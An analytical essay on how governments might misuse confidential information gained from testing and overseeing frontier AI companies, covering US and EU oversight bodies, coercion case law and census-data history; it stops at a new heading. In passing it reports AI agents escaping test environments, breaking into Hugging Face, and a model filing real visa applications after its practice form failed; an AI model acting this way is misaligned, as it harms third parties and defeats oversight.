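# How governments could misuse what they learn from overseeing frontier AI

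## What governments can learn about frontier AI companies

Governments oversee the companies that build advanced AI partly by collecting information about them that the public doesn't have. Officials test new models before customers can buy them, receive reports when something goes wrong, hold informal briefings and, in some places, can demand documents. Most of these arrangements date from 2023 or later, and governments quickly added to them in 2026, after AI systems had broken out of their test environments and attacked other companies' computers. The stated purpose is safety and security, but an official could also use this knowledge to pressure a company, take control of it, help a friendly competitor, or turn the technology on foreign rivals or the government's own citizens. How serious this danger is compared with the one oversight is meant to reduce (a few companies or people gaining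 power through AI that nobody can check) depends a good deal on what governments get to see.

### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. The main American companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. A government's visibility is how much it can know about what these companies are building, testing and releasing. Privileged information is the non-public part of what it knows, which it has because it oversees, tests or buys AI.

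A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large file of numbers that the developer adjusts during training by running huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips. Training is extremely expensive, but copying the file is cheap. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, alter it and remove its restrictions without the developer's help. For that reason, OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access over the internet.

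Safeguards are the measures that stop a deployed model from helping with dangerous tasks. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, runs separate programs that scan questions and answers for content such as instructions for making a nerve agent, and closes the accounts of people who keep trying. A jailbreak is a way around these measures, and it can be as simple as an oddly worded request.

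In a pre-release evaluation, a government body or another outsider tests a model before the developer releases it. The testers set tasks, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a piece of software, and record how often the model succeeds. If it refuses, they learn about its safeguards but very little about its abilities, so they often ask for a version that does not refuse. Government testers can therefore end up working with a more dangerous model than any customer can buy. They can do this without the weights, by sending queries to the developer's servers. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says he thinks it entirely possible, though not established, that China is stealing weights from US companies, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has.

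### What each kind of information makes possible

The powers in this table are possibilities, and several would be unlawful in most democracies.

| Kind of information | What an agency might hold | What it could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability results | Scores on hacking or weapons tests for a model not yet on sale | Claim the model for its own use, restrict it, or plan a purchase before anyone else can |
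| Weaknesses in safeguards | Working jailbreaks; access to a version that does not refuse | Justify an order against the developer; use the model for work that the developer forbids |
| Release plans | Launch dates, early-access partners, models held back | Delay a launch at a costly moment; tip off a competitor; trade on the news |
| Customer lists | Which companies, agencies and foreign governments use a model | Lean on customers to leave; learn what the customers are doing |
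| Security gaps | Holes in a developer's defences; flaws that a model has found in other people's software | Break in and copy weights; keep a flaw for spying instead of reporting it |
| Incidents | Escapes, thefts, near misses | Open or threaten a prosecution; choose when the public hears |
| Finances | Cash, debts, reliance on particular contracts | Judge how long a company could hold out in a dispute |

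A single report can give officials several kinds of information about a company. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Anthropic had set a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The report concerns an incident, but it also shows officials what the model can do unprompted, where the company's containment failed, and roughly when and how the company was testing.

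Governments mostly learn about AI companies' finances through channels unrelated to AI. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing with the Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026, and much of what a listed company tells that regulator becomes public. But an agency that learns about a private developer's finances in a briefing knows something that the developer's competitors and suppliers do not.

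### Testing by government institutes

The main American testing body is a small unit of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump. In autumn 2026, after Trump ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", it took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though CAISI remains more familiar.

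CAISI works by voluntary agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI has since renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement by CAISI's parent institute, NIST, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers "frequently" hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

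CAISI does not regulate, prosecute or spy, but its results reach other parts of government. Evaluators from across government may take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI and national security. When the Commerce Department set up that group in 2024, its members included the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. NIST also says that one purpose of the agreements is to give government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition", so an official who used test results to plan against China would arguably be acting within the agreed purpose. The Commerce Department also has its own powers over the industry, including deciding which foreign buyers may have advanced chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports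 that the department added seven Southeast Asian companies to its trade blacklist that month.

The officials who see the results first have been changing. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters item of 12 October based on reporting by The Information, described a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, cited two former officials, who asked for anonymity, as saying that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, a longer version of the story in a Peruvian newspaper,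 reports that critics fear the White House will politicise safety decisions and could soften or suppress findings in deference to the technology industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. These critics fear a government too friendly to the companies, but the same reporting line would also serve a White House that wanted to be hostile to one of them.

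The AP story also reports that the centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director, since one appointee lasted days and the next a few months. (*Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, puts the budget at $15 million, against almost $90 million for the British.) Its small size limits how much it can learn. But it has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Withholding a result gives officials an advantage over the public, because only the government and the developer know it.

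The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, calls it far larger and more powerful than the American unit. But it tests models by agreement with the developers and has no legal authority to demand access or block a release. It is not a regulator or a prosecutor, though it works closely with the parts of the British state that are. When the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in 2025, it announced a joint team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal uses of AI.

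### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the security agencies a formal role in pre-release testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. These two views suggest different uses for a test result, since one agency will want to contain a model that hacks well and another will want to have it.

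Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to set up a process for assessing how good AI models are at hacking. The agencies develop a classified method for measuring this, and the director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company can't be sure of learning the threshold. It can ask whether a model under development crosses it. If the model does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials on choosing those partners.

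The 30 days count back from release to trusted partners, which may come well before public release. Under this procedure, officials also help choose those partners, and early access to a strong hacking model is valuable to a bank or a security company. The order doesn't specify whether "access" means queries over a connection or a copy of the model on government machines.

Participation is voluntary, and under section 3(c) the order cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The order also calls for confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and limits on use. But under section 5 it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so developers would need a contract or another law to make those protections binding.

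The agencies that receive this information also have other responsibilities. The NSA spies abroad, defends military and intelligence systems, and uses AI models itself. The Treasury imposes financial sanctions. CISA protects civilian networks, the most clearly defensive role of the three. The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteer, to find software flaws and get them patched. The clearinghouse gives officials a running list of unpatched flaws.

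The agencies finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August, but the White House did not publish it. On 3 August, the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using the procedure (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that this had not changed on 10 September. In mid-November, officials were still discussing voluntary tests under the June order. Whether the framework has been published since September is unconfirmed. Without it, the risk of misuse is harder to judge, because the framework would presumably say who may see a developer's information, for what purpose, and for how long.

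### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company commits to four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee oversees the reports of both. The accord has no legal force and doesn't specify penalties, a supervising agency or the auditors.

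On paper, the audit information stays inside the company. Delo's commentary points out that the Accord contains no duty to notify regulators and no reporting deadlines. Sanger describes one addition to the similar pledges that Biden obtained in 2023. The companies agreed to embed outside experts in their development work and give them the power to blow the whistle. Nobody has said publicly whether these experts would go to the government, the board or the press.

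Officials could also obtain the audits through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* approves of letting companies choose their own auditors without government licensing. It also notes the argument that, because the companies made their promises in public, the FTC could punish those that break them. An FTC lawyer building such a case would presumably start by asking for the audit reports. Cato objects that the Accord leaves open when, how and on what grounds the government may step in.

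The administration is also following work on the accord more closely than its text requires. Members of its AI task force met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the White House announced afterwards. The companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee meet and review compliance by the January date.

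### The Super Intelligence Force and incident reports

That task force is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October and put under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, drawing on press accounts of the group's charter, lists the vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. The Force has no regulatory powers as a body, but a report that reaches it reaches all its members, who between them supervise the intelligence agencies, investigate companies for breaking consumer and competition law, and buy AI for the armed forces.

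The Force's main work so far has been incident reporting. On 9 October, after the news of the visa applications, it told AI companies that they must disclose and remedy incidents involving their models. In a statement obtained by Axios, it described disclosure as a national security obligation and not a voluntary step, but it gave no penalty for ignoring it (Aydogan 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Hoefer reports that at its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the Force put Michael in charge of designing how companies report breaches and hacks to federal officials. It also warned the companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on handling incidents.

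Clayton has compared the role to policing. In a television interview on 17 October, quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said that the public wanted to know that the government was doing that job, and that the Force was considering mandatory reporting. He also wanted "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies. Policing is in tension with that dialogue, since a company has less reason to be candid with someone who might punish it for what it says.

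By November the Force had turned towards incentives. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic-language article citing an unnamed official through Bloomberg, reports that the Force urged agencies on 12 November to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them. Reuters, in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, instead describes discussion of relief for operators of critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies, and treats Michael's work on reporting standards for AI developers as a separate item. The accounts may describe parts of one plan, or one of them may be wrong about who benefits.

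Supplying information to the Force seems to be voluntary in law. According to Delo's commentary, no federal statute or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. In practice, the head of American intelligence has told a company that it must report, and no published rule shows what would satisfy him. According to the Hindustan Times, the charter proposes examining whether to make reporting a legal duty, which would extend to attempts to bypass safeguards. Including those attempts would be a large step, because users make them, and reports on them would give the government information about a company's customers.

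The best argument for a duty to report is that companies have been slow to do so. According to CNA's report on the November meeting, OpenAI and others took weeks or months to disclose several cases of AI agents breaking out, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had found them. The Force has 120 days, until February 2027, to deliver recommendations to the president. Its report had not appeared by early December.

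### Legal duties in Europe and the US states

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any further information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate the model if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. It may bring in independent experts and request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses or misleads the Commission risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to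 the AI Office.

The European Commission buys little frontier AI and has no spy agency. But it also enforces competition law and has ongoing matters involving Google, Meta and Microsoft, where information about release plans or customers would be useful.

In the United States, the legal duties come from the states. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their own internal use of models, so California learns about systems that are not on sale. The office is a disaster-response agency that neither buys frontier models nor gathers intelligence, but the state's attorney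 general can sue over violations. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a 72-hour deadline and an office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Illinois has also adopted reporting duties.

Governments learn less from these duties than one might expect. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, examines the largest case of the year, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. California officials said that it fell below their threshold for mandatory reporting. Under the state's definition, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. The paper concludes that current regimes do not reliably ensure that incidents are reported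 or investigated, and that the public has learned of recent ones from researchers, victims, government testers and the companies' own announcements.

### Investigators, legislators and foreign governments

Agencies with general powers can also force disclosure. The FTC opened an investigation of several leading AI companies in the autumn, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that Ferguson, who opened the investigation, is also a vice chair of the Force, whose tasks include working out how existing liability law could apply to AI companies. Ferguson therefore has subpoena power through the FTC and a role in voluntary incident reporting through the Force.

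Congress is about to seek more information from AI companies. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both chambers in November and plan oversight of AI companies, including how they disclose safety incidents. One bill under revision, the FRONTIER Act, would expand incident reporting and add audit and disclosure rules for AI systems that help build their successors. A new cross-party caucus in the House of Representatives plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction, drawing on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. This channel is also informal, with even less in writing than the others.

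China's government has wide authority over its technology companies but limited insight into their most advanced models. According to Delo, Beijing has sent officials from its internet regulator and its economic planning agency into Chinese AI laboratories to discuss limiting the release of these models. It has spread oversight across several agencies, some of which lack the technical staff to judge a frontier model, and many of the best experts work in private institutes that cannot demand access. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. If the channel comes into real use, something a company discloses to Washington could reach Beijing in some form. According to Delo's commentary, that is unlikely to happen soon, because both governments would first have to obtain the information the channel needs, and leading companies in both countries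 do not now supply it.

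## What counts as misuse, and the argument that it is likely

A developer may dislike what an agency does with its test results or incident reports even when the agency has done nothing wrong, since oversight is supposed to have consequences. Three questions pick out misuse:

1. Did the government get the information by overseeing, testing or buying AI?
2. Did an official use it for an end outside the purpose for which the government received it, or outside the law?
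3. Would the action have been harder without the information?

An action counts as misuse of privileged information only if the answer is yes all three times.

Defining misuse by where the information came from excludes much bad behaviour. An official who threatens a company over something he read in a newspaper may be abusing his office, but he could have done the same if the government had never tested an AI model.

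If misuse means using information for something other than its stated purpose, a government can avoid the label by stating a broad purpose. The European Commission has to give a purpose when it demands documents under the AI Act, so a later use of those documents in an unrelated case would be fairly easy to spot. Purposes in the United States are harder to pin down, because the testing framework was still unpublished in September and NIST's aim of understanding international AI competition could cover almost anything. Adding "or outside the law" to the definition closes part of this gap, because a use can fit the stated purpose and still break a statute or the constitution.

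The last question uses "harder" rather than "impossible" because a government nearly always has another way to hurt a company. An official could start a dispute with a developer without knowing its finances, but if he knows it has four months of cash left, he knows how long to drag the dispute out. The question also excludes cases in which the government had the information but it made no difference. It is the most difficult of the three for outsiders to answer, since they would need to know what officials had read and what those officials would have done without it.

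An official can misuse information without threatening anyone, for example by trading shares on confidential news of a delayed launch. An official who threatens to cancel a contract because of a chief executive's public remarks is coercing the company, but may not be using privileged information.

### What the definition leaves out

Lawful enforcement can look like misuse to the company it targets. If California's attorney general sues a developer over an incident the developer reported, the state is using information it got through oversight, and the suit would have been harder without it. But the state collects these reports partly to enforce its law.

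Open nationalization would not be misuse of information either, though many people would think it a bad idea. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of policy options and research questions, lists nationalizing domestic developers as one way a US national AI project could come about, alongside a government's own project and a public-private partnership. If Congress did this by statute, voters could see what was happening, and the companies could challenge the terms in court. The boundary is less clear when the government gets control without a takeover. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a government project might monopolise the computing resources needed for frontier training, which would effectively ban everyone else and produce much the same result as nationalization. Officials who used confidential reports about companies' chips to bring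 this about, without a law that allowed it, would fall within the definition of misuse.

Some leaks are misuse, such as when an official passes a damaging test result to a journalist to wreck a company's stock listing. Others are carelessness, such as when an agency loses a laptop. Foreign espionage falls outside the definition, because a state that steals model weights from a developer has no oversight role to abuse, but oversight does give spies a second place to steal from. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which discusses building monitoring into AI chips, says that leaked information could also speed up the race between developers by showing them their competitors' breakthroughs.

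Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends its regulator to its own interests. In the misuse discussed here, the state instead uses its position against a company or the public. The two can occur together, for example if a developer with friends in an agency persuades it to use a competitor's test results against that competitor.

"State capture" is a confusing name for the danger because it normally means private interests taking control of the state, though it sounds like the state capturing companies. World Bank economists popularised the term around 2000 to describe companies in former communist countries that paid officials to write favourable laws, and South Africans know it from the inquiry into the Gupta family's influence over Jacob Zuma's government. Someone who warns of "state capture" by AI companies and someone who warns that the state will capture AI companies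 want nearly opposite remedies. "State-abuse risk" avoids the confusion. It is one part of power-concentration risk, since *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that power can concentrate in companies or in states, and that individuals have less agency in either case.

### Persuasion and coercion in US law

American courts distinguish officials who persuade from officials who coerce, but they have developed the distinction mainly in cases about speech, beginning with the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, whose duties included recommending prosecutions for obscenity. When most of its members found a book or magazine objectionable for readers under 18, the commission wrote to the distributor on official stationery. It asked for his cooperation, usually reminded him of its duty to recommend prosecutions,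 and told him that the local police had a list of the objectionable titles. Max Silverstein & Sons, the wholesaler for four New York paperback publishers in most of the state, received at least 35 of these notices. The state's attorney general conceded that several of the publications were not legally obscene. The company stopped filling orders for the listed titles, sent staff to collect unsold copies from shops, and returned them to the publishers. A police officer usually visited after a notice arrived to ask what the company had done.

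The commission had no power to ban a book or prosecute anyone, and Silverstein would have broken no law by ignoring it. The Court still found that he had not complied voluntarily, because people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution from public officers. It objected that the notices had made prosecution largely unnecessary and so removed the protections of a trial. It also noted that a distributor who loses a few titles has little reason to sue, so it mattered that the publishers could. A cloud provider or large customer that quietly drops an AI developer after a call from an official might also have little reason to sue.

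The justices still allowed officials to consult people privately if the aim was genuinely to help them comply with the law. Justice Harlan, in dissent, thought publishers and distributors of this size, presumably with good lawyers, could have refused and tested the commission's view in court. OpenAI and Google are far better placed to do that than a Rhode Island wholesaler, although they also have many more dealings with the government that they could lose.

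*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) comes much closer to the misuse of oversight information. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun-rights group, sued Maria Vullo, the former head of New York's Department of Financial Services. Vullo asked the courts to dismiss the case before trial, so the judges assumed the NRA's allegations were true. The account below is therefore the NRA's.

In autumn 2017 a gun-control group told Manhattan prosecutors about Carry Guard, an NRA-endorsed insurance programme, and the prosecutors passed the tip to New York's Department of Financial Services. The department's investigators found that the policy covered intentional criminal acts and that the NRA was promoting it without a licence. The NRA later conceded that the programme was illegal. Maria Vullo, who led the department, widened the investigation to other insurance sold through the NRA, much of it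 underwritten at Lloyd's of London. She also knew of technical infractions in insurance sold through other membership groups. According to the complaint, the New York State Bar Association and others offered policies similar to the NRA's.

On 14 February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. Two weeks later, Vullo met senior executives of Lloyd's. She told them that she wanted to use her powers to weaken the NRA, and that her department would be "less interested in pursuing" the unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to tell its syndicates, the groups of investors who underwrite its policies, to stop covering firearms and to cut back their NRA business. In return, the department would act only against syndicates that served the NRA. In April, Vullo sent letters to insurers and banks encouraging them to review their ties with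 gun-promotion groups. Over the rest of the year, Lloyd's and two other insurance companies, Chubb and Lockton, admitted violations and agreed not to provide NRA-endorsed programmes, even lawful ones. Lloyd's paid a fine of $5 million, Chubb $1.3 million and Lockton $7 million.

In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A claimant has to describe conduct that someone could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) lists four factors that lower courts use to decide whether conduct meets this standard: the official's word choice and tone, whether she has regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived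 a threat, and whether she mentioned adverse consequences. The justices called these factors useful guideposts but declined to make them a rigid test.

According to the Court's full opinion, reproduced by FindLaw (2024), an offer to overlook infractions can be as coercive as a threat to punish them. So an AI regulator that knows of several lapses at a developer could break the law by promising to be lenient. The justices also held that the illegality of the NRA's insurance did not excuse Vullo, which means an official can have a good case against a company and still use it for a forbidden purpose.

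If the allegations are true, Vullo's conduct meets all three conditions for misuse. She knew of the infractions as a regulator, she used them to weaken a political group, and without them she would have had much less to offer Lloyd's. But the justices asked a different question, whether she had threatened someone to suppress speech, and nobody litigated whether she could use regulatory information in this way.

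That focus on speech limits the ruling. Justice Jackson stressed in a separate opinion that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, since governments have to coerce people to enforce any law. If an official pressed an AI developer to stop criticising the president's AI policy, the case would closely resemble *Vullo*. But an official who used a safety report to get a lower price, or a version of the model without safeguards, might not be suppressing speech, and the developer would probably need another legal argument.

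The NRA also got very little from its victory. When the case returned to the lower court, the Second Circuit's *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025) gave Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from claims for damages unless earlier cases had made it clear that their conduct was unlawful. According to the judges, earlier cases involved pressure on speakers or on those who carried their speech, such as book distributors and a billboard company, whereas Vullo had put pressure on insurers over ordinary business with the speaker. The judges added that their own court had got the question wrong in 2022, so Vullo could hardly have been expected to know the answer in 2018. SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* records that on 23 February 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal. The claims against Vullo therefore ended without any court deciding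 whether the meeting with Lloyd's went as the NRA said.

An official who copied Vullo's alleged conduct today would have a much weaker claim to immunity. But the first official to do something similar with AI test results could argue, perhaps successfully, that no earlier case covered it. Third parties may also have trouble suing. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, people who alleged that federal officials had pressured social media companies to remove content lost because they could not show standing, a sufficient personal stake to bring the case. If a developer quietly gives in to government pressure, its users may face the same obstacle.

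### Three invented cases

Suppose a regulator receives a report showing that a new model can help a novice make a nerve agent, and orders the developer to delay the model's release until it has better safeguards. The order is not misuse of the report, however much it costs the company, because the regulator receives such reports so that it can stop dangerous releases. Even if the regulator had no power to order a delay and got one by hinting at trouble over a government contract, it would still be using the report for its proper purpose. The hint might well be unlawful coercion, but that is a separate wrong.

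Suppose an official delays the model because one of the president's donors owns a competing company. If he learned the launch date in a confidential briefing and timed the delay so that the donor's product would come out first, he has misused the information. If the developer had announced the date publicly and he used a general licensing power without consulting the confidential file, he is still corrupt, but he has not misused information from oversight.

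The official in this case will probably cite the safety report, so from outside he looks exactly like the honest regulator. He may even have mixed motives. US courts already deal with this problem when someone claims that officials retaliated against protected speech. According to the Second Circuit, the claimant must show that the speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision, and the official can then show that he would have made the same decision anyway. In the invented case, the test would be whether the agency would have delayed the model if the donor had not existed. The best evidence would be how the agency treated other models with similar results. The NRA could point to bar associations with similar insurance, but a developer would need its competitors' test scores, which it usually can't get.

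Finally, suppose that a president learns from a classified evaluation that a model can break into power grids, and takes over the company that built the model. The information came from oversight, and the takeover would have been harder without it. Whether this is misuse depends on whether the takeover serves the purpose of the testing and whether the law allows it. A president who relied on a statute written for such emergencies, kept the model offline and paid the company's owners would probably not be misusing the information. He would be misusing it if he stretched a power that Congress had granted for something else and then used the model against his political opponents.

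The cases in between are difficult, mainly because "national security" can describe both containing a model and using it as a weapon. The president might also have a sound reason for a takeover, but a year later the agency running the model might be using it for something nobody had mentioned. It seems best to judge each use separately, even if the takeover was justified.

### The argument that misuse is likely

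The case for expecting misuse rests on four premises:

1. Oversight gives the state information that others lack.
2. That information makes coercion, seizure or favouritism easier.
3. Some officials will want to use it in those ways.
4. Existing limits will not reliably stop them.

If all four are true, misuse will probably happen somewhere at some point. This does not mean that misuse will be common, or that the public would be safer if governments knew less.

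There is good evidence that some government agencies, above all the testing institutes, have privileged information, and new kinds of oversight could give governments much more. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that a government body that monitored AI chips could have extensive access to information about companies and the population at large. However, developers know far more than any government and mostly choose what to share and when, so governments may know too little to have an advantage worth misusing.

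On the second premise, Vullo's alleged offer shows how information can help a regulator, because she can promise to overlook only the infractions she knows about. Officials could use knowledge of launch dates and finances in a similar way. But a government that wants to hurt a company rarely needs its secrets, since it can cancel contracts, block exports or open an investigation. The justices in *Vullo* began with her authority over the insurers, and the investigation began with a tip from a campaign group. If a government's power over developers comes mostly from its authority, keeping information from officials would protect developers very little.

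Officials have used government records, including tax files, against people before, and even officials who aren't corrupt may be tempted to misuse what they learn about AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that centralising AI development may be crucial for governments to keep control of society and their monopoly on violence. A minister who believed that could feel a duty to take control of a developer. But officials may also have an incentive to avoid misuse, because governments want AI companies' models for their armies and economies. In the United States, companies provide much of the information voluntarily, so an official who abuses it can expect to get less of it later.

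The weakness of existing limits is easiest to see in the United States. The June 2026 order on AI testing creates no rights that a developer can enforce, and Vullo paid no damages. Confidentiality laws cover some disclosures, but a company may never learn that an official used its file against it. Still, these limits might deter misuse together even if each is weak alone. A frontier developer can afford excellent lawyers, it can cite a unanimous Supreme Court ruling if officials try to punish its speech, and hostile committees in Congress are looking for scandals. An official who expects trouble from all of them may decide not to misuse the information, and nobody would hear about those cases.

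## Earlier cases of oversight information being diverted

The argument that misuse is likely depends partly on some officials wanting to use confidential information for their own ends. AI oversight is too new to offer much evidence on this, but governments have collected confidential information for much longer in other fields. Historians, courts and journalists have documented three cases in detail: the US census, US tax files, and the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq. In each case, someone handed over information for a limited purpose, and officials then used it, or the access that came with it, for something else. None of these cases is quite like testing an AI model, and the census isn't oversight at all.

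### The census and Japanese Americans

The 1940 census recorded the race of everyone in the United States under a pledge of confidentiality. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them US citizens, from the West Coast to inland camps. In 2000, William Seltzer, a statistician at Fordham University, and Margo Anderson, a historian at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, discovered that the Census Bureau had helped. According to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*, the bureau released block-by-block figures that showed officials where Japanese Americans were living in California and six other states.

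These tables named nobody, so the bureau could say it had kept its promise to each person who answered. But an army clearing an area of one ethnic group mainly needs to know which streets to go to. The army had a list of Japanese nationals, because foreigners had been required to register with the government since 1940, but no such list of Japanese American citizens. It would very probably have gone ahead without the census, though more slowly.

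In March 1942, the Second War Powers Act suspended the Census Bureau's confidentiality rule, allowing the bureau to share its data with other agencies for use in the war. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reports Seltzer and Anderson's finding that the bureau had helped lobby for the change. In August 1943, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked for the names and locations of all people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Secret Service, then part of the Treasury, was investigating reported threats to the president. The bureau handed over the list in seven days, according to Fordham University, and The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say* reports that it named 76 people. Seltzer and Anderson also say that the bureau gave the FBI information about other people and war planning agencies information about businesses.

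The release of names stayed hidden for 64 years. The Census Bureau had always maintained that it never gave other agencies information about named people, and its apology in 2000 was for the tables. It had no records of the 1943 list. Seltzer and Anderson found the correspondence in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, who handled requests from other agencies, and presented it in 2007. RealClearHistory's *U.S. Census Was Complicit in WW II Internments* (2016) notes that they did not find that the bureau had supplied similar lists of Japanese Americans for other parts of the country.

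The scholars also concluded that the wartime act made the 1943 release legal, though History News Network's *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' individual data* reports that they considered it arguably unethical. The release still counts as misuse under this report's definition, because people had given their answers for statistics and the Secret Service used them for an investigation. Rules offer little protection in wartime if Congress can suspend them in a few weeks.

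The wartime provision expired in 1947. In 1954 Congress put the census laws into Title 13 of the US Code, which is still in force. Under section 9, the bureau may use people's answers only for statistical purposes, and nobody except its sworn staff may see an individual's form. An employee who reveals one can go to prison for up to five years. But Title 13 still allows the bureau to produce tables for small areas, the kind of information that caused most of the harm in 1942. In 2004 a privacy group obtained records showing that the bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security tables of where people of Arab ancestry lived, including some tables broken down by postal code.

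### Tax files before and after Watergate

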